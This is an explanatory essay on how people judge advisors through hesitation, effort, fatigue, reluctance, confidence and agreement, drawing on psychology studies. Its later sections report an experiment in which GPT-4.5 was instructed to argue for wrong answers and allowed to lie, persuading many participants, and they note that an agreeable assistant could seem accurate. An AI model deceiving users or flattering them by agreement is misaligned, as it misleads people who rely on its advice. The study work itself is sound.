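The players in that game saw response times as numbers on a screen. In conversation, listeners have to judge the delay for themselves, and speakers often fill it with "um" or "uh". Brennan and Williams, who called the listener's impression the "feeling of another's knowing", found that a delay counts against an answer but in favour of an "I don't know". The pattern held when they edited recordings so that replies came after one second or five, which suggests that the delay itself was responsible rather than something else in the speaker's voice. A filled pause had more effect than a silent one, and a rising pitch also made an answer sound less certain. They found no evidence that "um" and "uh" mean different things.

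The speakers' own reports suggest that listeners are right to treat answers and non-answers differently. Swerts, Krahmer and colleagues (2003), in *Audiovisual cues to uncertainty*, filmed 20 people answering 40 factual questions each. The speakers then rated, from 1 to 7, how sure they were that they would recognise the right answer in a multiple-choice test. These are the average ratings:

| | No delay | Delay | No filler | Filler |
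|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave an answer | 6.5 | 5.2 | 6.5 | 5.8 |
| Said they didn't know | 2.4 | 3.8 | 2.6 | 5.0 |

Swerts and colleagues suggest that hesitation reflects a search through memory in both cases. People search only briefly when they are sure of an answer or sure they never knew it. A slow "I don't know" often comes from someone who has the answer somewhere in memory, so it may be worth offering that person a few options.

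Faces followed the same pattern as voices. Speakers were more likely to look away, raise an eyebrow or pull a face when they were unsure of their answer. In a second experiment, observers could tell confident replies from doubtful ones with only the picture or only the sound, and did best with both. Krahmer and Swerts, in *How Children and Adults Produce and Perceive Uncertainty in Audiovisual Speech*, found a somewhat similar pattern in children of seven and eight.

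The listener, however, wants to know whether the answer is right, and the speaker's confidence is only a guide to that. In the filmed quiz it was a fairly good guide, with confidence ratings averaging 6.6 for right answers and 5.3 for wrong ones. But one speaker, asked who had illustrated a famous Dutch children's book, said "uh", stopped halfway through the surname and still got it right.

A newer experiment found a wider gap between confidence and accuracy. Yılmaz and colleagues asked 50 people 40 general-knowledge questions and had them think aloud before answering. People who said "uh" and "um" more were less confident in their answers afterwards, but they were no more likely to be wrong. Thinking aloud may have weakened the link between fillers and errors, because everyone had to keep talking while they searched for an answer. Even so, the result is a reason not to treat every "um" as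 a sign of error.

Listeners may also be missing a useful cue in speakers' hand gestures. Yılmaz and colleagues found that people who gestured more were more confident, especially when they hesitated a lot. Ozer, Eskenazi and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing others' knowledge through their speech disfluencies and gestures*, showed people videos of speakers giving directions. Viewers thought hesitant speakers knew less, but gestures didn't affect their judgments in either of two studies. However, gestures may not be equally informative when people give directions and when they answer quiz questions.

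Some of these sounds appear even when nobody is listening, so they are hard to dismiss as a performance. In *Distinct signatures of subjective confidence and objective accuracy in speech prosody* (Goupil and Aucouturier, 2021), 40 people sat alone and watched made-up words flash on a screen for 16 milliseconds. They said aloud which of two words they had seen and rated their confidence. Pitch tended to rise and then fall in confident replies, and to fall and then rise in doubtful ones. Loudness was more closely related to whether the reply was correct.

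Pitch differed even between right and wrong replies that the speaker felt equally sure about. A computer program that analysed pitch, loudness and duration could tell right from wrong with a score of up to 60%, where guessing would give about 50%. A voice can therefore carry some information about accuracy that the speaker is not aware of. But the program did only slightly better than guessing, and human listeners may not hear the differences it detected.

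### Noticing a pause and making use of it

Hearing doubt in an answer helps a listener only if they act on it. Cha (2015), in *Rapid Detection and Use of Non-verbal Confidence Cues During Adaptive Memory Biasing*, first filmed four students during a memory test. The students studied 60 words and then saw 120, saying "old" if they recognised a word and "new" if they didn't. They also entered their confidence on a keyboard the camera couldn't see. Forty other students watched the clips, which averaged about four seconds, and rated how confident the speaker was.

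The viewers judged the speakers' confidence well from little more than a face and a single word. When two clips differed in both the speaker's confidence and the viewer's rating, the viewer gave the more confident speaker the higher rating about three times in four. The delay before the word influenced viewers most, and something else in the face or voice added a little. Relying on the delay was sensible, because the speakers' quick replies were right more often.

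Cha calculates how much this skill could help. Someone who would get 69% of the answers right alone, and who receives hints that are right 75% of the time, can score at most 78% if all the hints look equally reliable. But if the advisor is guessing half the time and certain the other half, a listener who can tell which is which can ignore the guesses, follow the rest, and score 84.5%, even though the hints are no more accurate overall.

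Cha gave 75 new students the same memory test. A third saw a video of one speaker's reply before each word, a third saw the same reply as text, and a third got no hints. Both kinds of hint helped, but the video group did not do reliably better than the text group. In a later experiment, 24 students rated the speaker's confidence before giving each of their own answers. They did better than the earlier text group, though the comparison is weaker because the two groups came from separate experiments. People can apparently read a pause well but make little use of it until someone asks them to think about it.

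### A pause before a moral choice

People interpret a pause differently when the question is moral. In *How Quick Decisions Illuminate Moral Character* (Critcher, Inbar and Pizarro, 2012), 119 people read about two men who each found a wallet full of cash in a supermarket car park. Justin decided quickly what to do, while Nate decided only after long and careful thought. Each man handed in the wallet in one version of the story and kept the money in the other.

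People judged Nate less harshly than Justin when both men kept the money, and gave him less credit when both handed it in. They rated Justin's certainty at 6.2 out of 7 and Nate's at 2.3, and this gap accounted for the difference in their moral judgments. The story described Nate's deliberation as careful, but people took his delay mainly as a sign that he was torn.

In a second experiment, 553 students read about Pamela, a poor mother whose rich employer offers to triple her salary if he can adopt her son. She has reason to suspect his motives. Students judged her more harshly if she accepted after three seconds than if she accepted after three days, and they thought money had mattered more to her. A quick refusal made them think only slightly better of her than a slow one, and that difference could have been due to chance.

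Reading a delay as inner conflict can be unfair to someone who is only trying to remember. Suppose the nurse asks her colleague whether he checked a dose before giving it, and he hesitates. He may be thinking back over a long shift, but she may suspect he is deciding whether to admit he didn't. If she had asked for the correct dose instead, the same hesitation would have made her doubt his memory rather than his honesty.

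### When do listeners read a pause correctly?

Knowing how hard a question is helps a great deal in judging how confident someone is in their answer. Vuillaume, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Comparing self- and hetero-metacognition in the absence of verbal communication*, tested 48 women in pairs. One woman listened to two tones, decided which was higher and rated her confidence, while her partner watched and guessed the rating. The partner could hear the tones in one condition but not in another. Later, each woman watched a silent video of herself doing the task and guessed how confident she had been.

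The researchers calculated how well each set of ratings separated right answers from wrong ones. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Who gave the ratings | Score |
|---|---|
| The woman doing the task | 0.60 |
| Her partner, watching and hearing the tones | 0.59 |
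| Her partner, watching without hearing the tones | 0.53 |
| The woman herself, watching a silent video | 0.53 |

A partner who could hear the tones did about as well as the woman doing the task, probably because she could judge for herself how close the tones were. A partner who couldn't hear them relied heavily on response time. She could still guess the other woman's confidence somewhat, but her guesses hardly separated right answers from wrong ones. Nobody did much better when watching herself than when watching a stranger.

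Someone asking for advice is usually like the partner who can't hear the tones. If the nurse knew how hard her question was, she would often know enough to answer it herself. The scores were low partly because even the women doing the task had only a rough idea of when they were right. An advisor with a better sense of their own accuracy should be easier to read.

Experience with similar questions can partly make up for not knowing the answer. Goupil and Aucouturier, citing earlier experiments by Koriat and Ackerman and by Patel and colleagues, conclude that people can infer confidence from response times only if they have done the task themselves. That seems slightly too strong, because Cha's first group of viewers read the speakers well without taking the memory test, though any student knows what it is like to try to remember a word. A patient listening to a surgeon has no such experience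 and can't easily tell whether five seconds is a long time to think about a scan.

Listeners also do better if they know how careful the advisor is being. In further experiments by Gates and colleagues, people knew whether the person making a choice was feeling cautious or careless, and they drew weaker conclusions from the timing of a careless person's choices. This is the right inference under the drift-diffusion model, because a careless person answers quickly whether the question is easy or hard, while a quick answer from a cautious person suggests that the question was easy. A listener who doesn't know the advisor has to guess how careful they are being, and may mistake a careful answer for a doubtful one.

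A stranger's "um" is just as easy to misread. According to research that Yılmaz and colleagues summarise, English speakers produce about six disfluencies per 100 words on average, and more of them before rare words. A doctor who hesitates before the name of a drug may be having trouble only with the name. If the nurse has worked with him for years, she knows how he sounds when he is sure, so she can compare tonight's four-second pause with his usual one second.

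## How do effort, tiredness and reluctance affect trust in a human advisor?

A four-second pause before an answer usually sounds like doubt, but a nurse will probably trust a colleague's answer more if the colleague spent ten minutes looking it up. Effort sometimes increases people's trust even when it has made no difference to the result.

### Effort as a sign of quality

In *The Effort Heuristic*, Kruger, Wirtz and colleagues (2004) named the habit of judging quality by effort. They told people that a poet had spent either 4 or 18 hours on a poem. Those told 18 hours liked the poem more and thought a magazine would pay more for it. Other participants compared two paintings by one artist. Half believed that the first had taken 4 hours and the second 26, and half believed the reverse. People tended to prefer whichever painting had supposedly taken longer, and self-described art experts relied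 on the hours as much as everyone else did.

In a third experiment, people rated a picture of medieval armour after hearing that the smith had worked on it for 15 hours or 110. The stated hours affected ratings more when the picture was blurred. If advice works the same way, people will rely on signs of effort most when they can't judge the answer itself, which is often why they asked for advice.

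The effect is well known, but it has replicated only in part. According to *The effort heuristic*, an entry in FORRT's catalogue of repeated studies, Ziano and colleagues reran two of the experiments in 2023. The painting result held up, but the poem result failed to replicate with one group of online participants and was mixed with another.

People can also draw the opposite conclusion from the same hours of work. In *Of great art and untalented artists*, Cho and Schwarz (2008) reminded people of one of two common beliefs, either that good art takes effort or that it takes talent. What people concluded from an artist's effort depended on which belief they had in mind. Asking about the artist's talent before the quality of the work could change the result. A mechanic who identifies a noise in one minute could similarly seem brilliant or careless, depending on what the customer had been thinking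 about.

None of these experiments shows whether effort is a good guide to quality, because the poem and the paintings were the same whatever people believed about them. *Work More, Then Feel More* reports a small test of this, in which 35 people wrote advertising slogans, some with more effort than others. Those who had worked harder rated their own slogans an average of 4.84 out of 7, against 3.95 for the rest, but 24 independent judges rated the two sets about the same (2.54 and 2.48).

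On Freelancer.com, by contrast, workers who spent longer on their applications did go on to do better work. This is probably because a coder learns something by reading a job post carefully, while a slogan writer who keeps trying may have nothing left to find out. The colleague's ten minutes with a reference book should therefore count for more than ten minutes spent puzzling over the drip.

### How much thought looks right?

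People don't always prefer advisors who think for longer. In *Thought Calibration*, Kupor, Tormala and colleagues had 116 students read about Ted, who was choosing between two microwave ovens. In one version the ovens differed only in shade of grey. In another they also differed in several features that were hard to compare. Ted took either 30 seconds or nearly ten minutes, and always chose the same oven.

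When the choice was hard, students rated his decision 4.9 out of 7 if he had thought it over and 3.8 if he hadn't. When the options differed only in colour, the rating was 4.7 if he had thought for a long time and 5.2 if he hadn't, but that difference could be due to chance.

The next experiment used blackjack, where players try to get close to 21 without going over. Steve's cards were worth either 5, when no card could take him over 21, or 15, when a high card would. In every version he took another card, after thinking either a lot or very little. People then rated how much they would follow his advice on blackjack and on another gambling game, and how much they would trust his future decisions.

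A third group of 347 people believed they were waiting online while someone called Mark chose an oven. The wait lasted 15 or 90 seconds, and nobody described how hard Mark was thinking. These are the average ratings of willingness to follow Steve or Mark, out of 7:

| | Little thought | A lot of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Steve, easy hand | 4.30 | 3.25 |
| Steve, hard hand | 2.64 | 4.17 |
| Mark, easy choice | 4.38 | 3.91 |
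| Mark, hard choice | 3.57 | 4.27 |

It is reasonable to avoid advice from a player who agonises over a hand worth 5, because he may not understand the game. With a hand worth 15, however, people could see Steve's cards and how he played them, and he made the same move whether or not he had thought about it. They trusted him more because of how he seemed to decide. That might be a fair guide to how he would play other hands, but Kupor and colleagues measured only how much influence Steve gained by thinking, not whether thoughtful people give better advice.

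Mark's thinking was also faked with a timer, and a 90-second wait was enough to make people more willing to take his advice on a hard choice. Kupor and colleagues suggest that anyone who wants influence could adjust how much they appear to think to suit the situation.

This seems to conflict with the evidence on pauses, where a slow answer made listeners think the speaker was less likely to know. Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans (2020), in *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions*, offer a way to reconcile the two. Observers take slowness as a sign of doubt when someone is choosing based on their own preferences, but as a sign that the person has done the work when a task seems to need it. People in their experiments rated a colleague's sales forecasts as slightly more accurate when the colleague took a long time over them. A quiz question doesn't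 need that sort of work, because most people either remember the answer or don't.

A listener who misjudges how hard a question is will also misread an advisor's effort. A patient who thinks any doctor should know the safe dose of a common painkiller may lose confidence in one who looks it up. But if the patient has kidney disease that changes the safe dose, a doctor who looks it up is safer than one who doesn't.

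### Advice that costs money

A fee is also a cost, but to the listener rather than the advisor. Gino (2008), in *Do we listen to advice just because we paid for it?*, tested whether people give more weight to advice they have paid for. Participants estimated the dates of events in American history and could revise their estimates after seeing another person's. They knew the researcher had picked these estimates at random from an earlier session, so paying did not get them better advice.

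In one experiment, 88 people got free advice on one set of questions and had to pay $4 for advice on another. Their average weight of advice was 0.42 for the free advice and 0.62 for the paid advice. In a version where people could refuse advice, 69 of 73 accepted it when it was free, but only 41 bought it. The buyers gave paid advice a weight of about 0.72 and free advice only about 0.41, so their heavy use of paid advice did not simply reflect a general liking for advice.

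Gino then used a coin toss to decide which of the people who wanted advice had to pay for it. The weight was 0.51 for those who paid $1, compared with 0.38 for people in the same group who got it free. In the $2 group, the weights were 0.65 and 0.47. These groups were small, with 13 to 23 people in each. Gino attributes the effect to the sunk-cost fallacy, in which people feel they should use something because they have already spent money on it.

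On average, the judge and advisor knew about the same amount, so the best weight to give the advice was around 0.5. People who got free advice gave it slightly too little weight. Charging a fee increased that weight, and most people who paid relied on the advice too much.

Gino is the paper's only author, and Many Co-Authors' *Living #136*, a page about where the paper's data came from, has room for a statement from her but contains none. Independent evidence is therefore especially useful here. In *Paying is believing*, Robalo and Sayag (2018) gave people identical information that was either free or costly and asked them to update their beliefs. People gave too much weight to the costly information compared with the free, which pushed their beliefs towards the extremes but did not necessarily bring them closer to the correct conclusion.

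Outside the laboratory, a high fee can be evidence of a good advisor if good advisors can charge more than bad ones. Even then, the listener should consider the fee only when choosing the advisor, and not again each time the advisor speaks.

### Do professionals decide differently when they are tired?

The nurse should give her tired colleague's advice less weight only if tired people give worse advice. Most field research on this concerns decision fatigue, the idea that making many decisions wears people down and pushes them towards easier or safer choices.

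In the best-known example, *Extraneous Factors in Judicial Decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) found that Israeli judges granted about 65% of parole requests at the start of a session and almost none by the end. The rate returned to about 65% after a food break. Because the researchers thought the order of the cases was close to random, they attributed the pattern to the judges' mental state.

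Critics proposed other causes. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard pointed out that prisoners without a lawyer, who seldom win parole, tended to come last before a break. Glöckner noted that granting a request takes longer than refusing one. If judges take a break when they expect the next case to be long, the cases just before a break will mostly be short refusals, even if the judges never get tired. Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025) write in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare* that the critics mainly argued that the study exaggerated the effect. An unpublished replication found a weaker effect, and later studies of courts have had mixed results.

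Medical records show similar patterns. Gutman, Eskenazi Anoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Decision fatigue among military primary care physicians*, summarise earlier studies in which doctors prescribed more antibiotics as a shift went on, and in which orthopaedic surgeons were 33% less likely to schedule an operation for patients they saw later in the day. For their own study they examined two million visits to 317 doctors in Israeli army clinics. These are some of the results by hour:

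| Share of visits ending in | 8:00 | 12:00 | 13:00 | 16:00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency referral | 2.3% | 3.0% | 2.4% | 3.0% |
| Sick leave | 12.4% | 10.9% | 10.6% | 8.0% |
| Exemption from some duties | 7.8% | 5.9% | 7.0% | 5.6% |
| Antibiotics (for colds and similar infections) | 9.7% | 9.6% | 8.3% | 8.8% |

Emergency referrals and exemptions both moved back towards their morning levels around lunch, as they would if a rest helped. Antibiotic prescribing showed no consistent trend and was, if anything, lower in the afternoon, the opposite of the earlier finding.

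Tiredness may explain why the doctors' decisions changed during the day, but the patients may also have been different at different hours. A soldier who wakes up with a fever will probably go to the clinic at eight, and by four there is little of the day left to be excused from. A clinic about to close may send a doubtful case to hospital because nobody can keep watching the patient. Gutman and colleagues adjusted for each doctor's usual habits but not for how ill the patients were at different hours. The figures also don't show which decisions were right. Doctors who grant less sick leave at four may be too strict then or too generous at eight.

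The averages can also hide large differences between doctors. *Time-of-day changes in physician clinical decision making* followed 20 outpatient doctors and found that only a minority of them made reliably different decisions at different hours.

### A test with tired and fresh nurses

Andersson and colleagues avoided the problem of different patients by studying nurses on a Swedish telephone line, who listen to callers' symptoms and rate the urgency on a five-level scale. The morning and afternoon shifts overlap for part of the day, so nurses who have been working for hours take calls alongside nurses who have just started. Calls go to nurses essentially at random, so both groups hear the same mix of problems. The researchers also compared calls before and after breaks in busy periods.

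The researchers reasoned that a tired nurse would gather less information and rely more on habit, and so would choose her own most common rating more often. They also expected tired nurses to rate cases as more urgent out of caution. A journal accepted their plan for testing these predictions before they ran the main analysis, which prevented them from searching the data for any pattern that looked like fatigue. Many earlier studies lacked this safeguard.

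Neither prediction came true. In every main test, the data were more than 22 times as likely if tiredness made no difference as if it had the expected effect. This result conflicts with an earlier study by Allan and colleagues, in which nurses on a medical helpline made emergency referrals more often as their shift went on. The Swedish comparison is the stronger test because it takes differences between callers into account. Andersson and colleagues accept that a weaker effect, or one limited to particular settings, could still exist.

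Hardly any of this research measures whether advice was correct. Research on company earnings forecasts is an exception, because the forecasts can be compared with the actual earnings later. *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* includes a study of 605,835 such forecasts, in which analysts were less accurate when they had already issued many that day. But analysts may also have less time for each company on busy days.

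The Swedish result is a reason not to assume that a doctor's advice is worse at four in the afternoon than at nine in the morning. But it comes from a few hours of daytime phone calls. The nurse's colleague is in his eleventh hour of work in the middle of the night, which is a much harder test, so the result doesn't justify ignoring his yawning.

### Making allowance for a tired advisor

People can see tiredness in a face. In *Beauty Sleep*, Axelsson, Sundelin and colleagues (2010) photographed the same people after normal sleep and after sleep deprivation, and observers rated the sleep-deprived faces as more tired and less healthy. But to use signs of tiredness when judging advice, a listener also has to know what kind of mistake tiredness causes.

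The army clinics give a rough idea of how much to allow for a doctor's tiredness. Suppose patients at 4 p.m. were no sicker than those at 8 a.m., and tiredness alone raised emergency referrals from 2.3% to 3.0%. Then nearly one in four of the late referrals would not have happened in the morning. A patient referred at 4 p.m. might reasonably ask what the doctor is worried about, but should still go, because more than three in four such patients would also have been referred at 8 a.m. A patient told at 4 p.m. that they don't need hospital has no reason to discount that advice, since on these assumptions tiredness makes doctors more cautious.

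Trusting every tired advisor less would therefore be a mistake in one of these cases. The nurse also cannot use her colleague's yawns to choose which of tonight's answers to check, because he is just as tired when he is right as when he is wrong.

### Why people believe statements against the speaker's interest

Reluctance is most persuasive when the advisor has something to lose. In *On Increasing the Persuasiveness of a Low Prestige Communicator* (1966), Walster, Aronson and Abrahams had people read the views of either a convicted criminal or a respected official on how strict the courts should be. The criminal failed to persuade people when he argued for more lenient courts, but was about as persuasive as the official when he argued for stricter ones.

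In *Causal Inferences about Communicators and Their Effect on Opinion Change*, Eagly, Wood and Chaiken (1978) examined how listeners explain a speaker's position. Listeners may suspect that a speaker's background has given him a one-sided view of the facts, or that he is saying what his audience wants to hear. Participants who read a politician's speech in favour of protecting the environment thought him less biased, and agreed with him more, when his background or audience had led them to expect the opposite position.

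Some invented numbers show why this is sensible. Half of the cars that come into a town's garages with a certain noise need a new gearbox. Seven in ten mechanics report honestly what they find, and the other three always recommend the gearbox. For the moment, assume that every mechanic can diagnose the fault perfectly. Out of 100 customers:

| | Needs a gearbox | Doesn't need one | Chance that the advice is right |
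|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanic recommends it | 50 | 15 | 77% |
| Mechanic advises against it | 0 | 35 | 100% |

Only an honest mechanic turns work away, so a customer who hears "you don't need a new gearbox" can stop worrying about honesty, but should still worry about skill. If mechanics misdiagnose one car in ten, this advice is right 90% of the time, as often as honest mechanics' diagnoses in general. People who are impressed by an advisor's candour can easily forget that the advisor may be wrong, because an honest mistake looks just as candid as correct advice.

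Admitting ignorance can be a statement against interest too. Most advisors want to look well informed, so the nurse has good reason to believe her colleague when he says he would have to check. But if he fears blame more than looking ignorant, saying this protects him, and he might say it even when he knows the answer. She needs to know what he stands to lose to judge how much his reluctance means.

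### Feigned reluctance

A dishonest advisor can give up something small to be believed about something large. Suppose a mechanic tells a customer not to bother with new wiper blades, which would have earned him $20, and then recommends a gearbox that will earn him $900. If his frankness about the wipers raises the chance of selling the gearbox from 50% to 60%, he gains $90 on average for the $20 he gave up. His advice about the wipers may be true, but it is poor evidence that the customer needs the gearbox, because a dishonest mechanic would also find it worth giving.

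The sacrifice can also be much smaller than it looks. An estate agent on a 2% commission who urges a client to accept $390,000 now, instead of holding out for $400,000, seems to be arguing against her own interest. She gives up $200 and may save herself several weeks of work, while the client gives up $9,800. A client who notices that she is giving up commission, but not how little, will trust her for the wrong reason.

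An honest advisor and a dishonest one may sound alike even when both recommend less than they could have sold. A surgeon who advises against an operation they would earn money from seems especially trustworthy. But if the surgeons in the earlier study recommended fewer operations late in the day because they were tired, such advice might reflect tiredness more than integrity.

The three cues differ in what people make of them and in how easily an advisor can produce them on purpose:

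| Cue | What people infer | What the evidence suggests it reveals | How easily an advisor can fake it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort | Better work, and better judgment if the question looks hard | Sometimes care, sometimes only that the question was difficult | Easily, if the listener sees only the time taken or the finished work |
| Tiredness | Lack of sleep and poorer health | Possibly a shift towards certain decisions, with mixed evidence and few measurements of accuracy | Easy to act, but hard to hide late in a long shift |
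| Reluctance | Sincerity and lack of bias | Honesty, if the advisor gives up something that matters, but not skill | Easily in words or with a small concession, but not with a large sacrifice |

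## How well do people judge an advisor when nobody tells them who was right?

People don't have to rely on an advisor's manner if they can see how often the advisor is right, but often they can't. If the nurse runs the two drugs through the same drip and the fluid turns cloudy, she knows that her colleague was wrong. But if one drug only weakens the other, the patient may recover a day late, and nobody will connect the delay with the colleague's advice. Outcome feedback, or being told afterwards whether an answer was right, strongly affects which advisors people trust.

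### Confidence in place of a record

Psychologists have two accounts of how people treat a confident advisor. Under the confidence heuristic, a term from Price and Stone, people assume that a more confident advisor is more accurate, even when past results suggest otherwise. Under the calibration hypothesis of Tenney and colleagues, people want confidence to match accuracy, so a confident advisor who turns out to be wrong loses more credibility than a hesitant one. Both accounts predict that people will believe a confident stranger, but they differ on what happens once people learn how accurate the advisor is.

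Sah and colleagues tested this with 184 people, mostly students, who guessed strangers' weights from photographs of the head and shoulders. An advisor who had supposedly seen a full-body picture then named a ten-pound range and gave a confidence percentage. The researchers had invented the advisors, so they could vary confidence and accuracy separately. Confident advisors claimed to be 95% sure on average, and unconfident ones 30%. Over the first five photographs, an advisor was either right every time or wrong every time, and participants saw the true weight after each one. These are their average ratings of the advisor's credibility, out of 5:

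| | Confident advisor | Unconfident advisor |
|---|---|---|
| Right five times | 4.00 | 3.67 |
| Wrong five times | 2.23 | 2.84 |

Confidence helped accurate advisors and hurt inaccurate ones, as the calibration hypothesis predicts, but it had no reliable effect on how far people followed the advice. The weight of advice was 0.84 for accurate advisors and 0.54 for inaccurate ones. People moved about halfway toward even the inaccurate advisors' advice, perhaps because they remembered that the advisor had seen a better picture.

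In a second study, 377 people judged five photographs each. Some learned after each one whether the advisor had been right, and some never did. Others could find out for one lottery ticket, when the most they could earn on a photograph was two. The weight of advice now depended on confidence, except where feedback was free:

| Feedback on the advisor | Confident advisor | Unconfident advisor |
|---|---|---|
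| Free | 0.72 | 0.63 (difference not reliable) |
| None | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| For sale | 0.77 | 0.54 |

People without feedback could not tell the accurate advisors from the inaccurate ones. They rated both at 3.2 out of 5 for accuracy and gave their advice almost the same weight.

People who could buy feedback up to five times bought it 0.63 times on average when the advisor was confident and 1.58 times when the advisor was unsure. Yet one check on a confident advisor can reveal far more. Suppose half of all advisors are honest about their confidence and the other half are always wrong. If an advisor who claims to be 95% sure is wrong on the first check, the chance that this advisor is honest falls from 50% to about 5%. If an advisor who claims to be 30% sure is wrong, it falls only to 41%, because an honest advisor who is 30% sure is wrong 70% of the time.

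People who never bought feedback gave confident advice a weight of 0.83 and unconfident advice 0.42. Those who bought it at least once gave them weights of 0.67 and 0.68. The feedback may have led people to stop relying on confidence, but the buyers chose to get it, and may have been less influenced by confidence to begin with.

### Judging an advisor by agreement

Pescetelli and Yeung (2020), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, propose that people who get no feedback use their own confidence as a substitute. Someone who is certain of an answer can conclude that an advisor who disagrees is wrong, and trust that advisor less next time, but someone who is only guessing learns little about the advisor from a disagreement.

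Some arithmetic shows when this works. If a question has two possible answers, and the judge and the advisor make their mistakes independently, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

chance of agreeing = a × b + (1 − a) × (1 − b)

where a is the judge's accuracy and b is the advisor's. The table compares an advisor who is right 80% of the time with one who is right 60% of the time:

| Judge's own accuracy | Agrees with the 80% advisor | Agrees with the 60% advisor | Gap |
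|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 50% | 50% | 0 points |
| 70% | 62% | 54% | 8 points |
| 95% | 77% | 59% | 18 points |

Judges who are guessing agree with each advisor half the time and so can't tell which advisors are better. They can best test an advisor on questions they feel sure about, as long as they are usually right when they feel sure.

In their first experiment, Pescetelli and Yeung flashed two boxes of dots for 160 milliseconds and asked 46 people which box held more. One of four virtual advisors then gave a spoken opinion, using either "I'm sure" or "I think". Two advisors were right 80% of the time and two 60%. In each pair, one advisor was always right when saying "I'm sure", while the other's use of the phrase was unrelated to accuracy. Half the participants heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong.

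Participants heard from each advisor about 100 times. They were influenced more by accurate advisors and by those whose "I'm sure" was reliable. This was true with or without the tone, although the result for ratings from people who never heard it fell just short of statistical significance. People can apparently learn whose certainty is reliable without being told who was right.

The method fails when the judge and the advisor make the same mistakes. In the second experiment, with 46 new people, one advisor was right only 60% of the time but agreed with the participant 80% of the time, and backed about five in six of the participant's wrong answers. Another was right 80% of the time but agreed only 60% of the time, because this advisor usually disagreed when the participant was wrong. The second advisor is much more useful, but people without feedback rated advisors' competence by how often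 they agreed. Accuracy made no reliable difference to the ratings, though it had a small effect on how far people followed the advice. Even people who got feedback were somewhat more impressed by advisors who agreed with them.

A third experiment used advisors who were all equally accurate and agreed with participants equally often overall. One agreed more when the participant felt sure, and another agreed more when the participant was in doubt. People without feedback tended to trust the advisor who agreed with their confident answers. People with feedback rated that advisor lowest, probably because it told them little they didn't already believe.

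Two nurses who learned from the same outdated chart will confirm each other's mistakes and think well of each other for it. The same can happen with a person and an AI assistant, because language models learn from text written by people, including their common misconceptions. An assistant that tended to agree with its users would also seem accurate to those who judged it by agreement, however often it was wrong.

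### A helpful assistant and one that was always wrong

Most of these advisors offered only a number or a single sentence, but an AI assistant can also argue. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people could learn how reliable an assistant was by talking to it.

Participants first answered 30 questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, each with two possible answers. One asked whether the water level in a swimming pool rises or falls when someone takes a rock out of a floating canoe and puts it in the pool. It falls, but only 19% of people in an earlier trial got this right. Participants then discussed five of the questions by text with "an advisor". In the first three experiments, the advisor was GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from early 2025, which was told to argue for a particular answer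 and allowed to lie.

In the first four conversations, the advisor built a track record by arguing for the right answer every time, the wrong answer every time or, in some experiments, each of them half the time. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers counted how many people ended up choosing its answer.

In the first experiment, 123 students saw the correct answer after each conversation. On the fifth question, which they had felt very unsure about, the advisor persuaded 95% of those who had seen it be right four times, 80% of those who had seen a mixed record and 61% of those who had seen it be wrong four times, even though this last group rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7. When there are only two possible answers, an advisor that is always wrong is as useful as one that is always right, provided that people do the opposite of what it recommends.

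The second experiment, with 128 students, was the same except that nobody saw the correct answers. The advisor's record no longer made a difference, and the advisor persuaded 90%, 88% and 89% of the three groups.

The third experiment assigned 420 students at random to get feedback or not. It also made persuasion much harder. The fifth question was now one that the participant had answered correctly, with 95% confidence on average, so the advisor was always arguing for a wrong answer. Half the students had no conversation and saw only a one-line hint naming the advisor's answer. These are the shares who switched to the wrong answer:

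| | Advisor had been right four times | Advisor had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, no feedback | 38% | 48% |
| Hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| Hint, no feedback | 19% | 16% |

Without feedback, the assistant that had always been wrong did slightly better than the one that had always been right (48% versus 38%), but the difference was not statistically significant. The experiment does show that people who had no feedback did not learn to trust the better assistant more.

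Conversation was far more persuasive than a bare hint. But when people got feedback, a good record helped hints about as much as it helped conversations, at least on the researchers' main measure. People may have learned how reliable the advisor's answers were, as they might with a weather forecast, without forming a bond with it.

The 67% figure also shows that well-earned trust can lead people to make mistakes. These people gave up a correct answer they had felt sure of when the assistant was wrong for the first time. Their choice was reasonable, because they had just seen the assistant be right four times out of four, while two of their own four confident answers had been wrong.

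Jones and colleagues conclude that people start out with high trust in these assistants and then lose trust rather than gain it. The second experiment fits that conclusion, since nearly everyone followed the advisor whatever its record. The third fits less well, because the always-right assistant persuaded 67% of people with feedback and only 38% without it. That comparison wasn't one of the planned tests, but it suggests that seeing the assistant proved right can increase trust when people start out sure of their own answer.

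### Why didn't people learn without feedback?

People did resist many of the false claims. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, when students without feedback disagreed with the advisor, it persuaded 81% of them if it argued for the right answer and 48% if it argued for the wrong one. But the students who had resisted the always-wrong assistant were no more suspicious of it by the fifth conversation. They seem to have decided it was wrong about one question without concluding that it was unreliable.

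The design of the experiment partly explains this. Participants went into the first four conversations sure of their answers, but two of the four were wrong. An advisor that was always right agreed with the two correct answers and disputed the two wrong ones, while an advisor that was always wrong did the reverse. Each advisor therefore agreed twice and disagreed twice, so the method that Pescetelli and Yeung describe would have given both the same score. Jones and colleagues balanced the agreements deliberately, and they suggest that this may have stopped people from learning. Four conversations is also a short trial compared with 100 encounters.

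The questions were chosen to be tricky, and 45% of the answers that participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. If people's confident beliefs are more accurate in everyday life, they would soon notice that an assistant was always wrong. The result applies best to subjects where people have no view of their own or share a misconception, but they might well ask for advice on those subjects.

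People who rated themselves as more expert on the subject were no harder to persuade, though people who enjoyed effortful thinking were slightly harder to persuade. Participants also could not tell whether a bad advisor was mistaken or had instructions to mislead them, even when they knew it was often wrong.

No ordinary assistant tries to be wrong every time. The participants also earned nothing for correct answers, and people with more at stake might have questioned the advisor harder. All five conversations took place in one session.

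### Did the human advisors' doubt show?

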